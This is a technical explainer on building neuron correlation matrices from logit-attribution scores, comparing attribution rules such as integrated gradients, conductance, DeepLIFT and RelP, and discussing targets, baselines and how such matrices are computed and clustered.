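# Neuron correlation matrices built from logit attribution

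## What the method does and the terms it needs

A neuron correlation matrix built from logit attribution is a table with one row and one column for each neuron in a trained neural network. The cell for each pair of neurons holds a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely their effects on the network's output rise and fall together over many inputs. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, search these tables for groups of neurons that seem to work as a unit. Even a language model of moderate size has several hundred thousand neurons, and a list of groups would be much shorter.

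### Neurons, activations and logits

A neural network is a sequence of layers, and each layer computes its numbers from those of the layer before. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a learned weight, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives an example in which a neuron with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 receives the values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, so the weighted sum is 0.666. The nonlinear function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the neuron outputs 0.666. Another neuron in the same layer receives the same three values, but its weights give a sum of about −3.02, so it outputs zero. A neuron's output is called its activation for that input. A hidden neuron is one between the network's input and its output.

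The word "neuron" means slightly different things in different architectures. A convolutional network, the classic design for images, slides each filter over the whole picture, producing a map of values called a channel instead of the single number in the example above. Some researchers call each position in that map a neuron, but Feucht and Bau note that the papers they discuss mostly use the word for the whole channel. To get one score per channel, researchers usually add up the scores of its positions; *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) does the same for all the neurons of one filter. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, the relevant hidden neurons are the units of the MLP layers, which are blocks of ordinary neurons that alternate with the attention layers. A unit's activation is its value after the nonlinear function.

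The last layer of a classifier gives one raw score, called a logit, for each possible answer. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, trained small networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their networks take in 784 pixel values, pass them through hidden layers of 64 neurons and end in ten logits, one for each digit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. If a picture gives the digit 7 a logit of 2, the digit 1 a logit of 1 and the digit 9 a logit of 0, with the other seven so low that they hardly count, the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Adding the same amount to all ten logits would not change these percentages, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A neuron can therefore have a large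 effect on one logit and no effect on the answer, if it raises every other logit by the same amount.

A language model ends in the same way, but with one logit for every token (a word or a piece of a word) in its vocabulary. Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight language model from Meta, gives "essential" a probability of 0.75 as the next word after "Diagnostic services play an". The example comes from *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026).

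### The four steps

The first step is to choose a target, the quantity to divide among the neurons. The target is a function that maps the network's outputs to one number per input. In the digit network, it could be a fixed logit, such as the logit for 7 on every picture. It could also be the logit of the correct digit or the highest of the ten logits, both of which can belong to different digits on different pictures. Other researchers use the difference between two logits, or the logarithm of the probability that the softmax assigns to an answer.

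The next step, scoring, takes the trained network, the target and a collection of inputs called the discovery data, and returns a score matrix with one row per input and one column per neuron. Each entry is an attribution score, which measures how much that neuron raised or lowered the target on that input. Most scoring rules use the slope of the target, which is how fast the target would change if the neuron's activation changed slightly. For ten thousand digit pictures and one hidden layer of 64 neurons, the score matrix holds 640,000 numbers.

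The third step computes the neuron correlation matrix from the score matrix. In this example, it has 64 rows and 64 columns and covers 2,016 distinct pairs of neurons. The usual measure is the Pearson correlation, which compares how far two neurons' scores are above or below their own averages on each input. The correlation is 1 if the scores always move away from their averages in the same direction and in proportion, −1 if they do so in opposite directions, and 0 if they have no straight-line relation, even if they are related in some other way. The measure ignores scale, so a neuron with tiny scores can correlate perfectly with one whose scores are a thousand times larger.

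Finally, a clustering procedure uses the correlation matrix to sort the neurons into groups. Lange and colleagues, working with other measures of similarity, used a procedure from network science that searches for a division in which neurons in the same group are more similar than a chance model predicts. Sorting the matrix's rows and columns by group makes the groups appear as blocks of high values along the diagonal. Clustering neither requires nor produces labels, so a researcher still has to work out what a group does, for instance by looking at the inputs on which its members score highest.

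### Acting together and being active together

The method correlates attribution scores to find which neurons act together to produce an output. Correlating the activations themselves would be simpler, but it would show which neurons are active on the same inputs. Neuroscientists use two terms for this difference. A neuron's receptive field is the input pattern it responds to, and its projective field is what it drives through its connections to later stages.

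Lehky and Sejnowski (1988), in *Network model of shape-from-shading*, showed why a neuron's receptive field alone can mislead. They trained a small network to determine the curvature of surfaces from shaded images of simple shapes. Its units developed receptive fields much like those of visual cortex neurons that researchers commonly took for edge or bar detectors, and nothing in these fields suggested that the network's task was to recover shape from shading. Lehky and Sejnowski concluded that one must also look at a neuron's connections to later stages of processing, which they named its projective field.

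Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, apply the idea to artificial networks. They define a neuron's contribution as the combination of the two fields: how strongly the input drives the neuron, and how the neuron then affects the output. An activation reflects only the receptive field. ReLU activations are never negative, but contributions can be, because a strongly active neuron may lower the target.

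The two views can differ widely. In a made-up example, a network names scenes, and two of its neurons, A and B, respond equally to snow. A raises the logits of both "ski resort" and "mountain", while B raises the logit of "ski resort" and lowers that of "mountain". The target is the logit of the correct scene.

| Image | Activation of A | Activation of B | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
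| Ski resort, little snow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ski resort, much snow | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Mountain, some snow | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Mountain, deep snow | 4 | 4 | 4 | −4 |

The activations of A and B have a correlation of 1, so a method that used only activations would put the two neurons in one group. Their scores have a correlation of about −0.42. The neurons have the same receptive field but different projective fields, and only the scores reflect that difference. The scores also depend on the choice of target. If the target had been the "ski resort" logit on all four images, A and B would have had the same score on each image.

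The gap can also be wide in real networks. Lange and colleagues divide similarity measures into "upstream" ones, which compare how inputs drive two neurons, and "downstream" ones, which compare how two neurons affect the output. In their digit networks, the two kinds produced largely different groups of neurons. An attribution score that multiplies activation by slope partly reflects both fields, so two neurons can correlate because the same inputs drive them, because they affect the target in the same way, or both. The correlation alone is not enough to distinguish these cases.

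### Association and causal effect

A correlation is a statistical association, meaning that two quantities vary together in some set of data. A causal effect is the change in one thing when somebody intervenes on another. Intervening on a neural network is easy because a researcher can overwrite any activation and rerun the rest of the computation. The standard method is ablation, which means setting a neuron to zero, or to another reference value such as its average, and measuring how the output changes. Feucht and Bau describe an image network trained to name scenes, in which removing a single unit that responded to snow cut accuracy on the class "ski resort" by 9 to 10%. In the language example from Shilov and colleagues, zeroing six neurons was enough to change the model's most likely next word from "essential" to "crucial", which had a probability of 0.33 and does not fit after "an".

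The matrix combines causal and correlational evidence. Each attribution score estimates the causal effect of one neuron on one target for one input, but the correlation between two columns of scores is only an association, which a third factor can produce. For example, one neuron in the digit network might respond to the horizontal bar of a 7 and another to its slanted stroke, with the logit for 7 as the target. Both scores are high on pictures of sevens and close to zero elsewhere, so they correlate strongly, even though each neuron may contribute to the logit independently. The common factor is the presence of a seven, and the correlation could vanish in a set of pictures without sevens, even with the same network. Two neurons may also serve the same function but have a low or negative correlation if one contributes only when the other is inactive.

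For this reason, researchers who take a group seriously then ablate it as a whole. Shilov and colleagues call a group necessary if zeroing its neurons substantially changes the predicted next-token probabilities. They call it sufficient if those probabilities stay largely the same when they zero the other MLP neurons in the same layers, except for a few that matter on a large share of all prompts. Any group would pass the sufficiency test in layers that hardly affect the prediction, so they also check that zeroing the MLP neurons in those layers, including the group, damages the prediction. Melander and colleagues run a similar pair of tests on image channels, measuring classification accuracy.

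Passing both tests is much stronger evidence than a bright block in a matrix, but the tests only evaluate the group as a whole. The bar neuron and the stroke neuron might pass together even if they are two separate mechanisms that the same pictures happen to activate. A neuron that contributes nothing could also pass as part of the group. Ablating parts of the group, and testing it on inputs that activate only some of its supposed parts, would help detect both problems.

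### Names and versions

The method has no settled name, and searching for "neuron correlation" turns up work that uses other methods. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), for example, reports Pearson correlations between the activations of neurons in separately trained copies of a model, to find neurons that recur across the copies. *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* (2020) uses the term "functional neuron populations" and compares neurons by their activation, their selectivity for a class and the damage caused by ablating them.

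Three works come closer, since each scores hidden neurons on many inputs and then looks for groups in the scores. The earliest is Lu and Ester's *Checking Functional Modularity in DNN by Biclustering Task-Specific Hidden Neurons* (2019). Lu's web summary of the same title (2019) lists the scoring rules. The other two are by Melander and colleagues and by Shilov and colleagues.

| Work | Name for the groups | Attribution score | Grouping step |
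|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and Ester | Functional Modules | Guided backpropagation, DeepLIFT or conductance | Biclustering, which sorts neurons and inputs into groups at the same time |
| Melander and colleagues | Contribution modes | Integrated gradients, an average of slopes along a path from a baseline | A sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rebuilds each row of scores from a few recurring patterns |
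| Shilov and colleagues | Neuron communities | Activation times slope, without its sign | A graph of neurons that often rank among the top scorers on the same prompt, which an algorithm then divides |

None of the three papers computes a plain Pearson correlation between columns of scores. Lu and Ester, and Melander and colleagues, find their groups directly in the score matrix, without a neuron-by-neuron table. Shilov and colleagues build a similar table from counts. For each pair of neurons, they measure how far the number of prompts on which both rank near the top exceeds what the neurons' separate frequencies would predict. This resembles a correlation between yes-or-no scores and discards the size of each score. Dropping the sign can also put a neuron that raises the target in the same group as one that lowers it.

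The versions also differ in their targets. Melander and colleagues use the highest logit on each image. They explain that scoring every neuron against every logit would produce a three-dimensional array too large to decompose. Shilov and colleagues use the log-probability of the model's most likely next token. Both targets change from one input to the next, so a column of scores combines a neuron's effect on "panda" with its effect on "black widow". A group of neurons found from these scores may contribute to many answers or just one, whereas a fixed logit limits the search to neurons that matter for one answer.

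The discovery data vary most, and they need not be the network's training data. Melander and colleagues ran ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. Shilov and colleagues ran their language model on ten million prompts, half from educational web pages and the rest split between Wikipedia and mathematical text.

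## How one neuron is scored against one logit

A neuron is easier to score when the logit is a plain weighted sum of activations, because all the common rules can then give the same score. Their scores start to differ when a nonlinear function lies between the neuron and the logit.

### When the logit is a weighted sum

In the last hidden layer of a digit network with 64 neurons per layer, only weights lie between the neurons and a logit *z*:

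z = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₆₄h₆₄

Here h₁ to h₆₄ are the activations, w₁ to w₆₄ are the weights from each neuron to this logit, and b is the bias, a learned constant. Each neuron's score is its weight times its activation, which is its term in the sum. Suppose only three neurons are active, with activations 2, 0.5 and 3 and weights 1.5, −2 and 0.2, and the bias is 0.3. Their scores are 3, −1 and 0.6, and adding them to the bias gives a logit of 2.9.

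The main rules all give these numbers if the baseline, the reference value from which they measure an activation, is zero. Ablating the first neuron lowers the logit from 2.9 to −0.1, a drop of 3. Gradient times activation multiplies the logit's slope for this neuron, 1.5, by the activation, 2, which also gives 3. Integrated gradients uses the average slope as the activation grows from zero to 2, but the slope is 1.5 throughout, so the result is still 3.

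The three scores add up to 2.6, which is how far the logit would fall if every neuron were set to zero. This equality is called the completeness property. If the baseline is h′ instead of zero, a neuron's score is w(h − h′), and the scores add up to the change in the logit from that baseline.

### The same sum in a transformer

A transformer has a residual stream, a vector at each token position to which every attention and MLP layer adds its output. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes the output of an MLP layer as a sum over its neurons, where each neuron contributes its fixed output vector multiplied by its activation. Each token in the vocabulary has an unembedding vector, and the token's logit is the dot product of that vector and the final residual stream, meaning the sum of the products of their matching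 entries.

Because all of these steps are additions and multiplications by fixed numbers, a neuron's direct share of a token's logit is

h × (output vector · unembedding vector) / s

The number s comes from the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. If a neuron has activation 6 and output vector (2, −1, 0), and the logit's unembedding vector is (1, 1, 3), the dot product of the two vectors is 1. With s = 2, the neuron's score is 6 × 1 / 2 = 3. The formula treats s as a constant, although s depends on the whole residual stream, including this neuron's contribution. Ferrando and colleagues note that once the scale is fixed, normalisation becomes a linear map plus a constant, and its learned weights can be merged with the unembedding.

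This rule, called direct logit attribution, needs one run of the model and one dot product per neuron. The MLP neurons' scores alone do not add up to the logit, because the attention layers and the token embedding also write to the residual stream. The rule also leaves out a neuron's effect through later layers, which can be larger than its direct effect or have the opposite sign.

### Two neurons and a ceiling

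The simplest example of a nonlinearity has two neurons and a logit with a ceiling:

z = min(h₁ + h₂, 1)

The logit z equals the sum of the two neurons' activations, h₁ + h₂, until the sum reaches 1, and then stays at 1. One ReLU can compute this, as z = 1 − ReLU(1 − h₁ − h₂). Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use this example to explain saturation, in which a signal matters but small changes to it have no effect. The logit is 1 when both activations are 1 and 0 when both are 0, so the two neurons together account for the whole logit.

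Gradient times activation gives each neuron the score

h × ∂z/∂h

where ∂z/∂h is the slope of the logit with respect to that neuron's activation. The rule estimates the effect of removing the neuron by extending the current slope in a straight line back to zero. At h₁ = h₂ = 1 the sum is well above the ceiling, so both slopes are 0 and both neurons score 0.

Ablation removes a neuron instead of estimating its effect, and the score is the resulting drop in the logit. Removing only the first neuron leaves the logit at min(0 + 1, 1) = 1, so its score is 0, and the same holds for the second. Removing both lowers the logit by 1, but removing one changes nothing because the other is enough to reach the ceiling. Redundant neurons like these are a natural candidate for a group, but both rules give them a score of zero on the inputs where both neurons are fully active.

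Single ablation can overcount when a logit needs two neurons at once. Suppose z = min(h₁, h₂), with h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 2. Setting either activation to zero lowers the logit from 1 to 0, so each neuron scores 1 and the scores total 2, even though the logit is only 1. Gradient times activation gives 1 to the first neuron and 0 to the second, because only the smaller activation limits the logit at that point.

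Biases can also make gradient times activation give very different scores to nearly identical inputs. In an example from the 2017 paper by Shrikumar and colleagues, a ReLU has a bias of −10. An incoming value of 10.1 produces an output of 0.1, but the slope is 1, so gradient times activation scores the incoming value at 10.1. An incoming value of 9.9 gets a score of 0. Most networks have biases, but in a ReLU network with none between the neurons and the logit, gradient times activation would be complete, because doubling all the activations would double the logit.

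### Averaging the slope along a path

Integrated gradients avoids the problem of saturation by measuring the slope on the way up as well as at the end. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* introduced it in 2017 for inputs such as pixels. The hidden-layer version treats a layer's activations as if they were the input:

(h − h′) × average of ∂z/∂h on the straight line from baseline to actual activations

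All neurons in the layer move together along this line, each with the value h′ + α(h − h′) as α goes from 0 to 1. In the example with a ceiling and a zero baseline, both activations equal α, so their sum is 2α and reaches the ceiling halfway. The slope for each neuron is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. Each slope averages 0.5, so each neuron scores 0.5, and the total of 1 matches the effect of ablating both together.

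If the path is followed exactly, the neurons' scores always add up to the total change in the logit. At any point on the path, the logit's rate of change is the sum, over all neurons, of each neuron's slope times its speed h − h′. Integrating one neuron's term over the path gives that neuron's score, and integrating the whole sum gives the total change in the logit.

In practice, researchers measure the slope at a few points. Melander and colleagues use ten, and so do Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. If the ten points are α = 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, only four lie below the ceiling in the example. The fifth lies on the corner, where software normally sets the slope of a ReLU to zero, so each neuron scores 0.4 instead of 0.5. Researchers can detect this error by comparing the sum of the scores with the actual change in the target,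 and can add more points if the gap is large.

Moving the neurons together also matters. The formula in Arora and colleagues' paper changes one neuron while the others stay at their actual values. Taken literally, it gives exactly the single-ablation effect, because the average slope over an interval times the interval's length equals the change across it. Both neurons in the example would then score 0. The paper reports only ten backward passes for the method, far too few to move each neuron separately, so the code presumably moves many at once.

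Integrated gradients fails to split the score between the neurons when z = min(h₁, h₂). With activations of 1 and 2, the first neuron is the smaller one along the entire path, so it gets the full score of 1. A Shapley value would split the score evenly. It averages the effect of switching on a neuron over every order in which all the neurons could be switched on, which takes far too much computation for thousands of neurons. Shrikumar and colleagues (2017) proposed an approximation called RevealCancel, which gives each neuron 0.5 here.

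The straight-line path is a convention with some theoretical support. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that others had found counterexamples to the original claims that the method is unique. They identify sets of axioms that do determine it uniquely. One set combines completeness, linearity, a rule that irrelevant variables score zero, and a condition on how symmetric variables compare. A researcher who prefers other axioms could justify a different path.

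### Conductance

Conductance starts from a baseline input instead of baseline activations. For an image network, the baseline could be a black picture that gradually brightens into the real one. The network computes each hidden neuron's activation from the changing input. *How Important Is a Neuron?* defines a neuron's conductance by multiplying three quantities for each pixel: the slope of the target with respect to the neuron, the slope of the neuron with respect to the pixel, and the change in the pixel. It then averages this product along the path from the baseline to the real input and sums over all pixels.

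Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that the sum over pixels is unnecessary. By the chain rule, conductance equals

∫₀¹ (∂z/∂h) (dh/dα) dα

To compute a neuron's score for a logit, one brightens the image in small steps, multiplies the slope of the logit with respect to the neuron's activation by the change in that activation at each step, and adds up the products. If all activations grow in a straight line from the same baseline, this is identical to integrated gradients over activations; otherwise the two differ. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) states the general result that the total depends only on where the path starts and ends, but its division among the units depends on the whole path.

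In the example with a ceiling, suppose h₁ grows steadily from 0 to 1 as the picture brightens, while h₂ stays at 0 until the halfway point and then climbs to 1. The logit reaches its ceiling two thirds of the way along, when h₁ has risen by 2/3 and h₂ by 1/3. These are their conductances, even though both neurons end with the same activation.

*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) points out that an activation can also rise and fall again along the path. Suppose h₁ climbs to 1, then h₂ climbs to 1, and then h₁ falls back to 0. At the end of the path only h₂ is active, and removing it would bring the logit to 0. The logit rises as h₁ climbs and does not change afterwards, so conductance gives h₁ a score of 1 and h₂ a score of 0. Integrated gradients over activations, with a zero baseline, gives the reverse. The activation version is therefore easier to interpret when looking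 for groups of neurons to ablate on real inputs.

A third variant, which Arora and colleagues call IG-inputs, also brightens the input but averages the slope before multiplying it by the neuron's total change. In the example where h₂ starts late, the average slope is 2/3 for both neurons, so both score 2/3 and the total is 4/3 instead of 1. Papers describe all three variants as integrated gradients applied to hidden neurons, so a reader can't tell from the name alone which formula produced a matrix.

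*How Important Is a Neuron?* also compares conductance with simpler scores. For 100 ImageNet pictures, the researchers took the ten filters with the highest scores under each rule and measured how well their scores correlated with the effect of ablating each filter. The correlation was 0.92 for gradient times activation, 0.79 for conductance and 0.07 for activation alone. They caution that this test favours gradient times activation, because removing filters one at a time resembles taking a slope.

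In their 2018 paper, Shrikumar and colleagues removed 10% of the neurons in one layer of a digit-recognition network at once and compared the effect with the sum of those neurons' scores. In the second convolutional layer, the average error was 255.5 for conductance and 255.3 for the one-slope rule, which used the change from a reference activation. Averaging along a path, as conductance does, didn't help there, probably because digit networks rarely saturate. They still recommend against the one-slope rule in most cases, because other networks may saturate more.

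### DeepLIFT and guided backpropagation

DeepLIFT, one of the rules that Lu and Ester used, handles saturation without following a path. Its Rescale rule replaces the slope of each nonlinearity with the change in its output from the baseline divided by the change in its input. In the example with a ceiling, the input to the ReLU falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0, so the ratio is 0.5 and each neuron scores 0.5. In the 2018 comparison by Shrikumar and colleagues, the default version of DeepLIFT, which also uses RevealCancel, had an error of 145.7 in the second layer. The disadvantage of DeepLIFT is that it can produce different scores for two networks that compute the same function in different ways.

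Guided backpropagation, another of Lu and Ester's rules, uses the ordinary gradient but discards negative signals at each ReLU during the backward pass, so it can miss neurons that lower the target. In the example with a ceiling, it gives both neurons a score of 0.

### Relevance propagation and RelP

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the logit and distributes its value back through the network one layer at a time. Each unit divides its share, called relevance, among the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit has a relevance of 10 and a value of 5, with 4 coming from one neuron and 1 from another, the two neurons receive 8 and 2. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) shows that the basic version reduces to gradient times input when all nonlinearities are piecewise linear, as in a ReLU network. The two neurons below the ceiling would again score 0.

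The method becomes more useful in transformers, which have smooth nonlinearities, normalisation and attention. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, write each relevance score as an activation multiplied by a coefficient that takes the place of the slope. Computing the coefficient requires no separate algorithm. The model runs forward as usual, and the researcher treats certain quantities as constants when calculating the slopes. With a zero baseline, the score is

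h × modified slope of z

RelP treats quantities such as the gate inside SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, as constants. SiLU multiplies its input x by this gate, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on x. The curve reaches its lowest point at about x = −1.28. The slope there is 0, so gradient times input is 0 even though the output is −0.28. With the gate fixed at its current value of 0.22, the slope becomes 0.22, and multiplying it by −1.28 recovers the output.

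RelP also holds the scale of each normalisation constant. Suppose the residual stream is (3, 4) and the logit equals the first entry after normalisation. The stream's root mean square is 3.54, so the logit is 3 / 3.54 = 0.85. With the ordinary slope, the two entries score 0.54 and −0.54. These scores always sum to zero, because multiplying the whole vector by a positive number leaves its normalised version unchanged. With the scale held constant, the scores are 0.85 and 0.

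RelP also treats attention weights as constants. These weights determine how much a position reads from every other position, so if a neuron affects the answer by changing which earlier word the model attends to, RelP does not count that effect.

Many recent models also multiply two signals together inside each MLP. If the signals are 3 and 4, the product is 12, but each signal times its slope is also 12, so the scores add up to 24. RelP halves each slope, so each signal scores 6 and the total is 12. Arora and colleagues prove that with this correction, the total score stays the same from layer to layer in a Llama-style model. That total includes whatever bypasses an MLP layer through the residual stream, so the scores of one layer's neurons add up to only part of it.

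Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on 100 pairs of sentences in which the model had to name the recipient of an object. They compared its scores with those from activation patching, a form of ablation that replaces activations with those from the other sentence in the pair. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for the ordinary gradient. These scores were for whole MLP outputs, so the result does not directly show how accurate RelP is for single neurons.

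### What the rules cost

A forward pass runs the network on an input. A backward pass works back from the target towards the input and computes the slope for every neuron at once. The table shows roughly how many passes each rule needs to score every neuron in one layer on one input, assuming ten points for any rule that follows a path.

| Rule | Forward passes | Backward passes | Scores in the example with a ceiling |
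|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 1 | 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Single ablation | 1, plus 1 per neuron | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Integrated gradients over activations | About 10 | 10 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Conductance | About 10 | 10 | Depends on the path |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 2 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| RelP with a zero baseline | 1 | 1 | 0 and 0 |

For 10,000 digit pictures and a layer of 64 neurons, ablation takes 650,000 forward passes, while gradient times activation takes 10,000 forward and 10,000 backward passes. In a language model with several hundred thousand neurons, ablating each one on millions of prompts is infeasible. The gradient rule, conductance and RelP can score all layers in the same passes. *Latent Feature Attribution*, a guide to the relevance propagation library LXT, describes individual neurons' scores as a by-product of a single backward pass. Integrated gradients over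 activations needs a separate path for each layer to make that layer's scores complete.

### Choosing the target

The softmax depends only on differences between logits, so a neuron that adds 3 to every logit scores 3 on each of them without changing any probability. Summing several logits inflates the score further. In one experiment, Arora and colleagues use the sum of the five highest logits as the target, and the same neuron would score 15 on it.

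Several methods remove the shared part. The 2017 paper by Shrikumar and colleagues subtracts a neuron's average contribution to all classes from its contribution to the chosen class. Using a logit difference subtracts the neuron's contribution to one alternative. Another method scores the neuron on the answer's log-probability. With gradient times activation, this score equals the neuron's score on the answer's logit minus the average of its scores on all logits, weighted by their current probabilities.

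In the digit example, the probabilities are 67% for a 7, 24% for a 1 and 9% for a 9. A neuron might add 2 to the logit for 7, add 1 to the logit for 1 and leave the other logits unchanged.

| Target | Score of the neuron |
|---|---|
| Logit for 7 | 2 |
| Logit for 7 minus the mean of all ten logits | 1.7 |
| Logit for 7 minus logit for 1 | 1 |
| Logit for 7 minus logit for 9 | 2 |
| Log-probability of 7 | 0.42 |

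A logit difference is useful when the researcher knows which alternative to compare against. Ferrando and colleagues explain that a language model's preference for a word combines several factors, such as grammar and meaning, and that contrasting two words helps separate them. Arora and colleagues use the logit difference between the singular and plural forms of a verb after phrases like "The parents". A neuron that raises the logits of all verbs equally scores zero, so only neurons that help choose between "is" and "are" stand out. General text usually has no obvious alternative, so the log-probability is more practical there.

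However, the log-probability is itself nonlinear. Without the neuron in the table, the three main logits would all be 0 and the probability of a 7 would be one third, so the log-probability would fall by 0.69, not 0.42. The scores also shrink as the model becomes more confident. If the answer has a probability of 99.9%, the weighted average is almost the same as the neuron's score on the answer's own logit, so the difference is close to zero even for neurons that strongly support the answer. Inputs where the model is uncertain would therefore carry more weight in a correlation over many inputs. Shilov and colleagues avoid this by ranking neurons within each prompt, which removes differences between prompts in the overall size of the scores.

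Plain probabilities cause the same problem for any rule that measures changes from a baseline. In an example from the 2017 paper by Shrikumar and colleagues, a probability starts at 0.5 and depends on the sum of two signals. If the first signal is 50 and the second is 0, the probability rises to almost 1 and the first signal scores 0.5. If both are 100, the probability is still almost 1 but each signal scores 0.25, so the first signal's score halves even though its contribution to the logit doubles.

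A researcher must also choose which class's logit to use. Using the same class for every picture keeps the numbers in a column comparable, but it requires a separate matrix for each class, and for most pictures the network gives that class a low probability. Using the correct class requires labeled pictures. The top logit always belongs to the class the network predicted, so it can be found without labels. *How Important Is a Neuron?* uses the top logit, as do Melander and colleagues.

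Scoring a neuron against the correct class's logit and scoring it against the top logit give different results only when the network is wrong, but then the two scores can have opposite signs. Suppose a picture of a 4 gets a logit of 5.1 for 9 and 5.0 for 4, and a neuron adds 2 to the logit for 4 and subtracts 2 from the logit for 9. The neuron scores 2 if the target is the correct class and −2 if the target is the top logit. A slight change to the picture could reverse the order of the two logits and change the second score from −2 to 2. An accurate classifier makes few mistakes, so the choice of target should make little difference to most correlations.

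### Baselines, signs and positions

Every rule that measures a change needs a baseline. Gradient times activation implicitly uses zero, which for a ReLU neuron means it is off. Other options are the neuron's average activation over the discovery data, or its activation on a reference input such as a black image. A black image does not necessarily produce zero activations, because biases can keep hidden neurons active when all pixels are zero. Shrikumar and colleagues (2017) suggest choosing the baseline by deciding what to measure differences against. For DNA sequences, which have no natural blank, they used the background frequencies of the four letters or an average over shuffled sequences.

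The baseline can determine whether a neuron gets a nonzero score. In the example with a ceiling, suppose the baseline is each neuron's average activation, 0.5. The logit is already 1 at that baseline, so there is no change to explain and integrated gradients gives both neurons 0. For their verb experiments, Arora and colleagues also use a paired prompt as the baseline, such as "The parent" for "The parents". Neurons that respond equally to both prompts then score zero, which isolates the plural. Ordinary text has no such pairs, so they use a baseline of zero when only one prompt is available.

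A positive score means that the neuron raised the target relative to the baseline. Its weight can still be negative, because the MLP neurons of models like Llama can have negative activations, and a negative activation times a negative slope raises the target. Papers on patching sometimes subtract in the other direction. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues measure the change from the original prompt to the replacement, so a neuron that supports the original answer has a negative score. Reversing the sign of every score leaves the correlation matrix unchanged, but it matters when combining scores from two papers. Leaving out the change in activation is more harmful. *How Important Is a Neuron?* criticises an earlier rule, internal influence, which averages the slope alone. Under that rule, a neuron that goes from 0 to −1 and lowers the output by 1 gets a score of +1.

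Finally, one neuron can have many activations on a single input. An image channel has one at each position, and their scores are usually summed. Melander and colleagues explain that completeness justifies this sum, which gives the channel's net share of the target. But the sum hides cancellation, so a channel that scores 4 in one corner and −4 in another gets a total of 0, the same as a channel that was never active.

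In a language model, an MLP neuron has one activation for each token. Arora and colleagues treat the same neuron at two tokens as two separate units, but a correlation matrix with one column per neuron has to combine the neuron's values across tokens or select one. Direct logit attribution uses the value at the last token, because only that token's residual stream feeds the logits for the next word. Shilov and colleagues also score neurons only at the position where the model makes its prediction. For a prompt like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", scoring only there leaves out neurons that respond to Dallas at an earlier token and whose output reaches the last token through attention. Adding up the scores over all tokens would include them, but a neuron's total could then depend on the prompt's length.

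## From scores to a correlation matrix over the training data

Once every neuron has one score per input, the rest is ordinary statistics. In the score matrix S, let Sₖᵢ be the score of neuron i on input k, with N inputs and n neurons in total. To get the correlation matrix R, a researcher first subtracts each column's mean mᵢ and divides by its standard deviation σᵢ:

Zₖᵢ = (Sₖᵢ − mᵢ) / σᵢ

The correlation of neurons i and j is then the average product of their two columns:

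Rᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σₖ Zₖᵢ Zₖⱼ

The sum runs over all inputs. R is symmetric, and its diagonal entries are all 1 because every neuron correlates perfectly with itself.

A neuron whose score never changes has a standard deviation of zero, so its correlations are undefined. This happens with ReLU neurons that stay off for every input. NeuroX, a software library for analysing neurons, sets the undefined values to zero before grouping, so each of these neurons ends up in its own group.

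The calculation needs only running totals of the scores, their squares and their pairwise products, so a researcher can process the inputs in batches without storing S. Storing R is harder. Shilov and colleagues count 86,016 MLP neurons in six layers of Llama-3.1-8B, or 14,336 per layer. At four bytes per entry, the matrix for one layer takes about 0.8 gigabytes. A matrix for all 32 layers would have about 105 billion distinct pairs of neurons, which would take about 420 gigabytes.

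Leaving out the division by σᵢ gives the covariance matrix. When the scores are complete, its entries add up to the variance of the target's change from baseline, because that change is the sum of the scores. If a layer has two neurons whose scores have variances of 4 and 1 and a covariance of 1.5, the variance of the target's change is 4 + 1 + 2 × 1.5 = 8, of which 3 comes from the two scores varying together. The correlation between the scores is 0.75, whatever their scale.

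Lange and colleagues discuss the same choice between covariance and correlation for activations. They cite an argument that covariance is more meaningful because the directions of greatest variance in activations affect learning and match differences that people notice. But with covariance, a few highly variable neurons could dominate the grouping of a whole layer, so Lange and colleagues compute both.

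### Similar tables in published work

No published work appears to compute Pearson correlations between columns of logit-attribution scores over training data. The nearest table of neuron pairs is in *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which describes an automatic pipeline for explaining circuits in language models. On each prompt, *ADAG* gives every neuron in the circuit five scores, one for each of the model's five highest logits. It compares two neurons' lists of scores by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are orthogonal. It does the same for the input tokens that drive each neuron, combines the two similarities and averages the result over the prompts on which both neurons appear.

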